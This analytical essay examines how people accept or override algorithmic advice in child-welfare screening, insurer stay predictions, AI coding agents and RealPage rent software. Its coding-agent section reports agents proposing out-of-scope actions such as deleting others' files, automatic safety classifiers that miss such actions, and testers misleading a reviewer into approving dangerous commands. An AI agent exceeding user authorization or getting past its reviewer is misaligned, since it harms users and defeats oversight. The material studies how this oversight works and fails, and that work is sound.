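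Access to the county's database was probably essential, because a worker who saw a low score could still look up the family's history there and find the correct figures. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

The approval rule may not explain all of the rise from 58 to 71 percent. Calls that should have carried the label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score workers saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the label and the extra approval had caused the rise, calls that lost the label through the fault should have been investigated at a rate closer to 58 percent. Few scores were that far off, so this comparison is rough. But the tool's arrival may have contributed to the rise by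 prompting workers to look harder at every family's records.

Unlike in Kentucky, refusals did not widen the racial gap. After workers began using the tool, they investigated more high-scoring calls about both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. The approval rule may have helped by making a second person look at each refusal, but this is only a guess because the two settings differ in many other ways.

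### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The nH Predict case concerns a performance target. Such targets can make software's recommendations hard to reject even when the screen has no box or approval rule. Older Americans who leave hospital often need weeks of care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Many have Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides government-funded health benefits and decides how much of this care to cover. In May 2020, UnitedHealth, the largest seller of these plans, bought naviHealth, whose nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay.

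According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. No court has established how UnitedHealth used the goal or what happened to employees who missed it.

A 1 percent margin leaves almost no room for judgment. For a hypothetical patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, the margin is four hours, so one extra day would exceed it. If the goal applied to an employee's average instead, 20 such patients would give her a combined margin of 3.4 days on 340 predicted days. If she let one patient stay four days longer, she would miss the goal unless another patient left early. She would have to ration a small number of overrides, as in the *Budgeting Discretion* model, and might have none left for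 the last patient who asked.

Nobody has published an override rate for nH Predict. Even if someone had, a close match between predicted and actual stays would be hard to interpret. The predictions might be accurate, but they might also come true because the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, which gives most patients a strong reason to leave. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on how patients fared afterward, or on how long similar patients stayed when their coverage wasn't tied to a forecast.

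The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of requests for care after hospital discharge in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The increase followed UnitedHealth Group's purchase of naviHealth, so naviHealth's software may have contributed. But the timing is weak evidence because many other things can change at an insurer in two years, and a denial rate doesn't measure how often employees disagreed with the software.

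UnitedHealth says employees don't use nH Predict to decide coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum describes the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need in the facility and at home. The spokesperson says that coverage decisions follow the government's Medicare criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit over the tool has no merit.

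This reply and the reported goal could both be accurate. Even if no rule tells an employee to follow the prediction and she applies the Medicare criteria to every patient, she might read a borderline case differently if her manager measures her against the prediction. Whoever set that target would then have much of the effective authority over a decision that is formally hers.

In November 2023, the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it had substituted nH Predict for the claims review it had promised. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that members would not have paid as much for their insurance if they had known. Two claims survived the insurer's motion to dismiss. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, they depend on how UnitedHealthcare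 described the way it makes claim decisions. These claims therefore depend on who made the decisions in practice, not only on who had the right to make them.

Much of the dispute since then has been over documents. UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the evidence it had to produce in the first stage, and the judge refused. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that on March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce records, granting the plaintiffs' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and the motions to certify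 a class were still to come. The documents may show how often employees departed from nH Predict's predictions and what consequences they faced, but so far the claim that the tool was binding in practice remains an allegation.

### Does friction explain the differences?

Among the four systems with known rates, refusals become rarer as refusing becomes harder.

| System | What refusing took | Share refused | Other influences on staff |
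|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alerts in Medina | Dismissing an alert and giving a reason | 92% | Many alerts of this kind have little relevance |
| Kentucky's presumption of release | A few words by phone | About two-thirds | Blame if a released defendant offends |
| Allegheny's labelled calls | A supervisor's approval | 34% | Too few staff to investigate every call |
| Polish profiling | Changing a category under restrictive rules | Under 1% | Lack of time and fear of supervisors |
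| nH Predict | Departing from a reported 1 percent target | Unknown | Managers' targets, according to STAT |

The threshold model predicts this order, but the same order could appear even if friction had no effect. Organisations have reason to make refusal easy when they expect the advice to be wrong often, and hard when they trust it. A hospital that required a phone call to override each interaction alert would severely delay prescribing. Allegheny County required approval to override only the highest scores, where the predicted danger to a child was greatest and workers were most likely to agree anyway. If systems with better advice also tend to have more friction, a comparison between systems will attribute to friction some acceptances that were due to the quality of the advice.

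The quality of the advice can't explain everything either, because Polish clerks almost never overrode a formula that failed basic standards and that many job centres considered useless. Of the systems with known rates, Poland's offers the best evidence that people accepted recommendations they did not believe in. Even there, the records don't show whether the restrictive rules, the supervisors or the lack of time mattered most.

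Pressure on staff can also raise or lower an override rate, depending on which choice is more likely to get the operator into trouble. A Kentucky judge who feared a scandal had a reason to refuse a recommendation to release someone, while a Polish clerk who feared her supervisor had a reason to accept the computer's category.

The four rates also measure slightly different things. The Medina figure includes physicians who promised to do most of what the alert advised. The Kentucky figure describes the median judge, while the Allegheny figure pools all workers and leaves out waivers that supervisors turned down. Choosing different cases would also change the order of the rates. Doctors overrode 37 percent of the painkiller alerts. In the hard-stop trial, where going ahead usually meant phoning the pharmacy, clinicians reordered the drug 43 percent of the time. Unless the painkiller alerts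 were unusually hard to dismiss, overrides were more common where they took more effort.

Cutoffs within a single system offer a better test. In Allegheny, families with placement scores of 17 and 18 have nearly the same predicted risk, but only a score of 18 brings the label and the need for a supervisor's approval to drop the call. A jump in investigations between the two scores would measure the combined effect of the label and the approval requirement, much as Albright used Kentucky's cutoff to measure the effect of a recommendation. To separate the two effects, the county would have to label some calls without requiring approval to drop them.

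## Approval records from AI coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands on a developer's computer. A developer can usually refuse a proposed action with one keystroke and, unlike a hotline worker in Allegheny County, doesn't need anyone's approval. The burden comes from the number of requests, which can run to hundreds a day. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent used to stop for approval three times while fixing one failing test: before running the tests, before editing the source file and before running the tests again.

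Developers can approve actions one at a time or approve a class of actions in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of its Codex agent can approve a type of action for the rest of a session. Many agents also accept standing rules, and most have a setting that turns off all approval prompts.

Approving a class of actions can permit more than a developer expects. A developer who is tired of approving Python scripts may allow every command that begins with "python", but a Python script can delete files or upload them, so the rule permits almost anything. A sandbox is a safer way to reduce prompts because it limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, so the agent can run them without asking. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in its agent,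 Claude Code, by 84 percent.

### How often developers approve

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. Neither article gives a sample size or time period, so the two figures are weak evidence of a rise. In one week of Kiro command-line sessions, users approved 97.1 percent of requests.

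Kiro asked for permission before only 15.8 percent of actions, so users refused about 0.5 percent of all the actions it proposed. The approval rates leave out developers who had turned the prompts off. In the same week, 13.4 percent of Kiro sessions started with every tool trusted. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance.

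Most permission requests are probably for routine commands that deserve approval. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of its plans, so they are willing to refuse. But a plan gives a developer much more to disagree with than a request to list the contents of a folder, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that developers read plans and ignore permission requests.

### Watching the agent, or no longer reading

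Not reading every approval prompt can be reasonable. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds to read properly and one in 1,000 commands is harmful. A developer who reads every prompt spends almost three hours for each harmful command caught. That time is well spent if the command would have destroyed a company's customer database, but not if it would only have deleted a scratch file.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers the best evidence that experienced users change how they supervise. It covers interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more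 experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions suggests that they have not stopped paying attention altogether. But users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop an action they could otherwise have refused at the prompt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

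Users' reasons for interrupting coding agents are also less reassuring than the interruption rate. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 14 percent, the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, perhaps because dangerous actions are rare or because users don't notice them.

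Other studies point more towards inattention. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and warned designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

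Some developers check the finished code instead of the steps that produced it. In a survey of 203 coding agent users, reported in CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Checking the code can catch bad code, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear there. For example, a developer won't learn from the code that the agent also copied a password to another server.

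*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fall in both groups. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, it doesn't measure how often automatic approval goes well.

### What would tell them apart

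Approval and interruption rates fit both explanations. Other measurements would separate them better.

| Measurement | If users are watching | If users have stopped paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands | Users refuse them or interrupt quickly | Most go through, especially late in a session |
| Time spent on each prompt | Longer for unusual or destructive commands | Equally short for all commands |
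| Questions about what a command does | Users can answer after approving it | Users can't answer |
| Harmful actions caught in real work | The share holds steady as automatic approval rises | The share falls |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) combines several of these measurements. The researchers measured decision time, comprehension and confidence while 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests. Reading time alone is hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

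In Anthropic's version of the planted-error test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks with Claude Code's approval prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 percent). They caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

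This is strong evidence that people can click through prompts without taking them in, and the fall over a session looks like fatigue. However, the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own files would presumably catch more. The testers also received every prompt, so the result provides little evidence about experienced users who turn prompts off and watch the agent's progress instead. Testing those users would require planting a harmful action in an automatic session and timing how long they took to stop it.

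Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in which an automatic checker reviewed actions. A model graded the harm. Users weren't randomly assigned to either mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where mistakes do more damage. The difference could come partly from differences in the work people did in each mode.

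### Letting a classifier answer the prompt

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon have responded by having a second AI model review requests in the user's place. Claude Code's version, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, because developers can undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that labels them safe or unsafe. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation can't influence the result.

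The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reconsiders whatever the first blocked, reasoning step by step. In tests that Anthropic reported in March, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of "overeager" ones, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic accepted a tradeoff in adding the second stage, which cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17 percent.

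The 0.4 percent comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' own work, but the 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 actions. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. An employee had refused each of the 52 or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes any that nobody noticed. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backward for those who carefully review every action.

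Codex's automatic reviewer checks only requests to act outside the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of the denied cases and asked the user in 3, so the user faced 3 interruptions instead of 720. In separate tests on invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled it into approving commands it should have stopped.

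Kiro's version sends unclear cases to the user. During a week of internal use, about 30 percent of actions went to its reviewer, which referred roughly 2 percent of those to the user and blocked under 1 percent.

### The permission nobody wrote down

A classifier has to determine what a command does and whether the user agreed to it. The second task seems harder. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

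Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old files from certain experiments. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved.

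Across such tasks, the checkers approved 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex. They also blocked between 10 and 37 percent of authorized actions. These percentages aren't a fair ranking of the products because each checker judged its own agent's proposals, and Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions. But none of the checkers was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorized one.

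The cause was mostly missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the recorded actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and they blocked fewer authorized actions. With the limits stated from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Using a stronger model can't replace this sentence, since that model would also lack information about whose files the user meant.

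A person answering the prompt might know, much as the property manager knew about the broken lift. Automatic approval takes that judgment away from the user. But users can apply what they know only if they notice the problem, and sending them fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they will.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its instructions. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the seven. Others reviewed only 10 actions selected by a model, which included all seven. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8 but were no stricter, blocking 54 percent of the seven.

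Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were away. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions when asked. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so its higher approval rate is less certain.

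### Defaults in late 2026

Products still disagree about whether automatic review should be the default.

| Product | Starting point | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Classifier reviews actions | On by default for terminal and VS Code sessions |
| Codex | Sandbox, with requests to the user outside it | Available as a setting |
| Kiro | Requests to the user unless a rule applies | Off by default |
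| GitHub Copilot code review | Advice on whether to approve a code change | Off until an administrator allows it |

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended it to every plan. Administrators can set a different default, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

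OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who answers a request without widening the sandbox. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) covers a later step, the approval of finished code changes. Administrators decide whether Copilot's approval can count.

The change in Claude Code's default also makes future usage data harder to compare with the February study. Users in that study had to turn on automatic approval themselves, so its spread was some evidence of their trust in the agent. New users today may have it on without having chosen it.

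## Court documents on how RealPage's rent software handled acceptance and refusal

The US government alleges that users of RealPage's rent-pricing software could accept a recommendation with a click but had to give a written reason to refuse one, that disagreements went to a superior, and that RealPage pressed customers to turn on auto-accept. As alleged, the software combined most of the features that experimenters have tested one at a time.

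In January 2025, the Department of Justice and ten states filed an amended complaint against RealPage and several large landlords, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). Paragraphs 61 to 74 give the government's account of how property managers accepted and refused recommendations, and quote RealPage's internal guidance and training materials. Other parts of the complaint draw on testimony from landlords' and RealPage's staff.

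These are allegations that were never tested at trial, because RealPage settled first, without admitting wrongdoing. The plaintiffs also chose which sentences to quote. When RealPage earlier asked the court to dismiss the case, the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Response in Opposition to Defendant RealPage’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025) pointed out that a judge at that stage must accept the allegations as true and does not decide whether the defendants broke the law.

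Internal documents can still be good evidence of design and intent. If a training document tells staff to turn a setting on, the setting exists and somebody at RealPage wanted customers to use it. The document can't show how many customers used it, or whether their rents changed as a result.

### The nightly recommendation

The allegations about acceptance concern two products, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which share much of their code. The government says landlords used them in buildings with about 3 million flats. RealPage's third pricing product, Lease Rent Options, relied mainly on information landlords typed in themselves.

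According to the Department of Justice, the software recommended a rent every night for each floor plan, a group of similar flats such as a building's two-bedrooms. It compared actual leasing with a forecast and recommended a change if the two did not match. It based the size of the change on an estimate of how renters would respond to different prices, drawn partly from competing buildings' confidential lease data. It could also recommend an increase when leasing matched the forecast, if competitors' rents had risen.

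The next morning, the property manager could accept each recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter another figure, for renewals as well as new leases.

### Refusing one floor plan at a time

The government alleges that a manager could accept all the recommendations at once but had to refuse them one by one, with "specific business commentary" for each refusal. Keeping the previous day's rent counted as a refusal, so leaving every rent in a building unchanged took more work than accepting every recommended change.

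Suppose a building has 12 floor plans and a comment takes two minutes to write. Accepting every recommendation takes one action, while leaving every rent unchanged takes 12 comments, or 24 minutes. The software makes new recommendations each night, so the same disagreement can come up again the next day. If the lift is out of order for three weeks, the manager may have to give that reason every morning.

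RealPage allegedly told managers that preferring another price was not a good enough reason for rejecting a recommendation, and that they had to name something the model couldn't take into account, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building. This rule is sensible when a manager knows about something like a broken lift. RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) gives similar examples of good reasons to depart from a recommendation, including roadworks, flats that aren't ready and a new building across the street. It also mentions Hurricane Harvey, which left many Houston households looking for somewhere to live in 2017. Many landlords there chose to cap their rents.

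The rule makes refusal harder for a manager who has the same information as the model but thinks the model has weighed it wrongly. In 2023, according to the government, a landlord complained that AIRM was recommending rent increases at a building with too many vacancies while comparable buildings were cutting rents. A senior RealPage executive replied that the model would recommend the highest price it could without affecting demand. The model already accounted for vacancies and competitors' rents, so neither was clearly an acceptable reason for refusing.

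The requirement also apparently applied only to refusals, so a manager could accept a bad RealPage recommendation without explaining why. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, giving written reasons helped students reject bad suggestions, but those students had to justify their acceptances too.

According to the government, one customer complained to RealPage that the design was trying to persuade people to accept recommendations, "almost like we made it hard to do anything but". This is one person's opinion, and the quotation is too short to show why a customer would say "we" or whose design decision the speaker meant.

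Other passages in the complaint suggest that many customers used their own judgment. At a RealPage event in July 2021, landlords discussed the factors outside the model that they considered when accepting or changing a price. The government objects to competitors having this conversation, but the conversation also suggests that changing prices was an ordinary part of their work. Some overrides raised the rent. At an online meeting in May 2021, one user said the model had been too slow to respond at about a third of the buildings they managed, so they were charging more than it recommended. A justification box would also discourage overrides like these.

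### Advisers and supervisors

A refusal and the reason for it usually went to a RealPage pricing adviser. According to the Department of Justice, property managers had until 9:30 a.m. to review the recommendations, and the adviser then put the agreed prices into effect within an hour. If the adviser disagreed with a refusal or the reason for it, the dispute went to the landlord's regional manager, typically the property manager's boss.

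Advisers also escalated disagreements about the direction of a change, for example if the software recommended raising a $2,000 rent to $2,060 and the property manager wanted to cut it to $1,950. In a training session for a customer, a manager of the advisers said the adviser would "stop the process" and contact the property manager's supervisors. The plaintiffs don't specify which rent applied in the meantime. If it was the previous day's rent, a property manager could at least delay an increase by objecting to it.

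The government doesn't report how often advisers disagreed with refusals, how often regional managers sided with the advisers, or whether frequent refusals harmed anyone's career, so *q* and *k* in the threshold model are unknown and could both be small. In Allegheny County, workers dropped a third of the labelled calls even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

Landlords who used the advisory service also allegedly agreed to quote rents to prospective tenants only from AIRM or YieldStar, to design leasing agents' commissions to encourage revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. A property manager benefits from a lower rent that fills a flat if her employer judges her by occupancy, but may not if it judges her by revenue growth.

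Some large landlords had their own revenue managers, who might review refusals in place of a RealPage adviser. RealPage required them to take a several-day course, lead pricing calls with property managers and pass a written exam. The government argues that this training taught competing landlords to use the software in the same way. But software companies often train their customers, and property managers may find a colleague easier to persuade than an outside adviser.

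The government also counts at least 683 zip codes in which one RealPage adviser was responsible for buildings managed by different landlords. It alleges that RealPage did nothing to avoid this, even when the buildings competed. The same adviser could therefore review refusals at two rival buildings.

### Auto-accept and its limits

According to the Department of Justice, the default limits for auto-accept were a change of 3 percent in a day and 8 percent in a week. A landlord could choose other limits or turn the feature off.

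A further option, partial auto-accept, applied to recommendations above the limit. If the daily limit was 4 percent and the software recommended a 5 percent rise, the rent went up by 4 percent. A $2,000 rent would rise to $2,080 instead of the recommended $2,100. If the software still recommended $2,100 the next day, the remaining $20, a rise of just under 1 percent, would be well within the limit. Partial auto-accept could therefore spread over two days a large increase that the manager might otherwise have had to approve.

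The weekly limit matters more than the daily one for a long run of increases. Rises of 3 percent a day would add 23 percent in a week, but the weekly limit holds the third day's rise to about 1.8 percent and prevents further increases until the next week. The table shows the most a $2,000 rent could increase under the default limits if nobody intervened, assuming each week's limit is measured from the rent at the end of the previous week.

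| Time | Highest rent without review | Total rise |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $2,060 | 3% |
| Day 2 | $2,122 | 6.1% |
| Day 3 to end of week 1 | $2,160 | 8% |
| End of week 2 | $2,333 | 16.6% |
| End of week 3 | $2,519 | 26% |
| End of week 4 | $2,721 | 36% |

The 36 percent is an upper bound. The rent would rise that much only if the software kept recommending large increases for a month, the flat stayed empty throughout, and nobody at the landlord's office intervened. The figure also refers to the advertised rent, which a tenant in the middle of a lease doesn't pay. If the limits applied equally to reductions, they would have allowed a 28 percent fall over the same period.

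RealPage allegedly worked to get customers to use auto-accept. In its guidance for setting up new customers, the company told staff to confirm that auto-accept was on. AIRM training materials described a plan to build trust until customers would "let auto accept run with very wide parameters", which the materials equated with accepting all recommendations. Advisers learned to have an "accountability conversation" with customers reluctant to widen those parameters.

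The government alleges that RealPage trained advisers to suggest that customers who didn't want auto-accept turn it on with limits of 0 percent, a setting at which it never accepts a price change. According to the government, the customer would then have agreed to auto-accept in principle, and the adviser would only have to argue for wider limits. This is some of the strongest evidence of intent in the complaint, because a 0 percent limit does nothing to set rents. RealPage might have had an administrative reason, such as wanting every account set up the same way, but the other training materials fit the government's explanation better.

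Still, a company can want customers to accept more of its recommendations because it believes they are good, without wanting customers to overcharge. At least one large landlord had also thought about its settings. In January 2018, Greystar's director of revenue management told her counterpart at a competitor, Willow Bridge, what daily and weekly limits Greystar normally used and on which days of the week it used auto-accept.

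The plaintiffs don't report how many buildings used auto-accept, how wide their limits were, or what a manager had to do to reverse an automatic change. RealPage's records might show how much difference the feature made. If a landlord had a 3 percent daily limit and didn't use partial acceptance, a recommended increase of 2.9 percent would have taken effect automatically, while one of 3.1 percent would have waited for a manager. If managers approved nearly all the increases just above the limit, auto-accept mostly saved them time. If they reduced or refused many of them, auto-accept probably let through increases that a manager would have stopped.

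### Prices that moved after a refusal

After a manager decided on the rent for a floor plan, the software used that rent as the starting point for pricing each flat with that plan. It took into account features such as the view, how long the flat had been empty and when the new lease would end, and produced a table of prices for different move-in dates and lease lengths.

One of these adjustments, lease-expiration management, was meant to keep too many flats from becoming vacant at once. If many leases were due to end in twelve months, the software set a higher price for a twelve-month lease than for one of eleven or thirteen months. The Department of Justice alleges that this feature could raise a price but never lower it, and that it operated whether or not the manager had accepted the floor plan's recommended rent.

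Suppose the manager refuses $2,060 and keeps the two-bedroom floor plan at $2,000. If the software then adds $25 to twelve-month leases, a renter who wants one will see $2,025. The price is lower than it would have been without the override, but the renter isn't offered the $2,000 the manager chose.

Spreading out lease endings is useful to any landlord, even one with no competitors. The government mainly objects to an option called market seasonality, which based the adjustment partly on when competitors' flats would become vacant. Landlords could choose whether to use it, and RealPage recommended it. One of the largest US landlords used it at 98 percent of its properties. The government argues that, with the option on, competitors' confidential data still influenced a landlord's prices even if its managers overrode every recommendation. This argument doesn't show how large the influence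 was.

Managers could also have lowered what a tenant paid by accepting the recommended rent and then offering a concession, such as a free month. The government alleges that RealPage discouraged this too. Its best-practice guidance was to "eliminate concessions", and it told leasing staff to quote the exact price in the table. In a 2023 presentation to customers, RealPage reported that the share of flats with concessions had fallen from about 30 percent in 2013 to under 15 percent. Its advice may have contributed, but RealPage also notes that occupancy rose nationally over roughly the same period, and landlords with fewer empty flats have less need to offer discounts.

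RealPage instead says it discourages negotiation because discrimination between renters is less likely when everyone is offered the same published prices. It acknowledges that some landlords negotiated anyway. The concern about discrimination is reasonable, since Kentucky's bail decisions show that discretion can harm some people more than others, but it applies less to a discount that a landlord offers to everyone.

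### Guardrails on the recommendation

The government also alleges that RealPage built rules into the software that tended to keep recommendations high. RealPage called these rules guardrails. The software applied them before showing the manager a recommendation, so they affected what she was accepting or refusing.

| Guardrail | When it applied | Alleged effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | The model would otherwise recommend less than the lowest rent at comparable buildings | Kept the recommendation at or above that minimum |
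| Governor | The day's best rent would bring in less revenue than the previous day's | Recommended the recent average rent instead |
| Revenue protection | Demand looked too weak to meet the occupancy target | Aimed for fewer leases at higher rents |
| Sold-out mode | A floor plan had reached its target number of leases | Recommended the highest rent at comparable buildings |

The lowest rent among comparable flats was a hard floor for the software's recommendations, but the highest was only a "soft ceiling". If comparable flats rented for $1,900 to $2,300, the software could recommend $2,350 but not $1,850. The floor wasn't a hard stop, because the manager could still enter $1,850, but she would have to refuse the recommendation, write a reason and perhaps defend it to her boss.

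The governor was also one-sided. The software recommended the day's best rent if that would bring in more revenue than the previous day's rent, and the recent average if it would bring in less. A landlord might reasonably not want to cut rents because of one slow day, but a rule meant only to smooth out chance variation would treat an unusually good day the same way. The government acknowledges one restraint on increases, a 5 percent cap that AIRM applied in some circumstances.

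AIRM's revenue protection mode could produce recommendations that puzzled customers. According to the Department of Justice, a landlord complained in May 2022 that AIRM was recommending rent increases even though the building was heading for too few leases. The floor plan was already near the bottom of the market, and the model could find no rent above the hard floor that would attract enough tenants, so it lowered its leasing target and set the rent for that smaller number of leases. The landlord couldn't turn the mode off, and the RealPage adviser suggested that the landlord lower its own leasing target instead.

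RealPage (2024) denies that its software ever recommends keeping vacant flats off the market. That may be true even if the government is right about revenue protection, because a flat advertised at a rent that few people will pay is still on the market. RealPage adds that buildings using its software have fewer vacancies than the national average, but this comparison doesn't show how many they would have had without revenue protection.

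The government alleges that sold-out mode became more dependent on competitors' rents in 2022. Until then, once a floor plan reached its target, the software recommended 95 percent of that floor plan's own highest recent rent. Afterwards, it recommended the highest rent at comparable buildings. RealPage at least considered changing this again because it made prices jump.

The guardrails could have created more override friction for rent cuts than for increases. Formally, a manager had to give a reason for charging either more or less than the recommendation. But suppose demand weakens, and she and the model both calculate that a flat that rented for $2,000 should now rent for $1,940. Without the governor, the software recommends $1,940 and she accepts it with a click. With the governor, it recommends about $2,000, and she has to justify refusing it even though she agrees with the model's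 calculation. Weak demand may not be accepted as a reason, because the model already accounts for it.

The plaintiffs quote a RealPage data scientist who explained that the model would have reduced a rent but revenue protection prevented it. This is good evidence that the rule sometimes overrode the model's calculation. It doesn't show how often that happened, how large the difference was, or what managers did next. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains a settlement that would bar RealPage from impeding overrides, still describes the guardrails' effect only as a tendency to push rents up.

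### RealPage's account

In its June 2024 statement, RealPage said that customers set their own rents, have "100% discretion to accept or reject" its software's recommendations, and are never punished for declining them. It also said that the software recommends raising, lowering or keeping rents the same, depending on the landlord's aims. On a more recent product page, *Smarter Revenue Management for Multifamily Operations*, RealPage promises that customers "always have the final say".

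In its FAQ of October 2022, RealPage warned that following the model 100 percent of the time might be a sign of using it badly. This is hard to reconcile with its training materials, in which it looked forward to customers accepting all recommendations. By RealPage's own account, critical reports about the software began to appear that same month, so the company had a reason to emphasise its customers' independence. Yet in the same FAQ it predicted that customers would follow 80 to 95 percent of recommendations, an odd figure to publish if it wanted to play down the software's influence. By 2024, according to Multifamily Dive, RealPage was putting acceptance for new leases below 50 percent. RISMedia's *RealPage Sues Berkeley Over Ban on Rental Pricing Software* (2025) reported the company's claim that customers declined more than half of the suggested prices.

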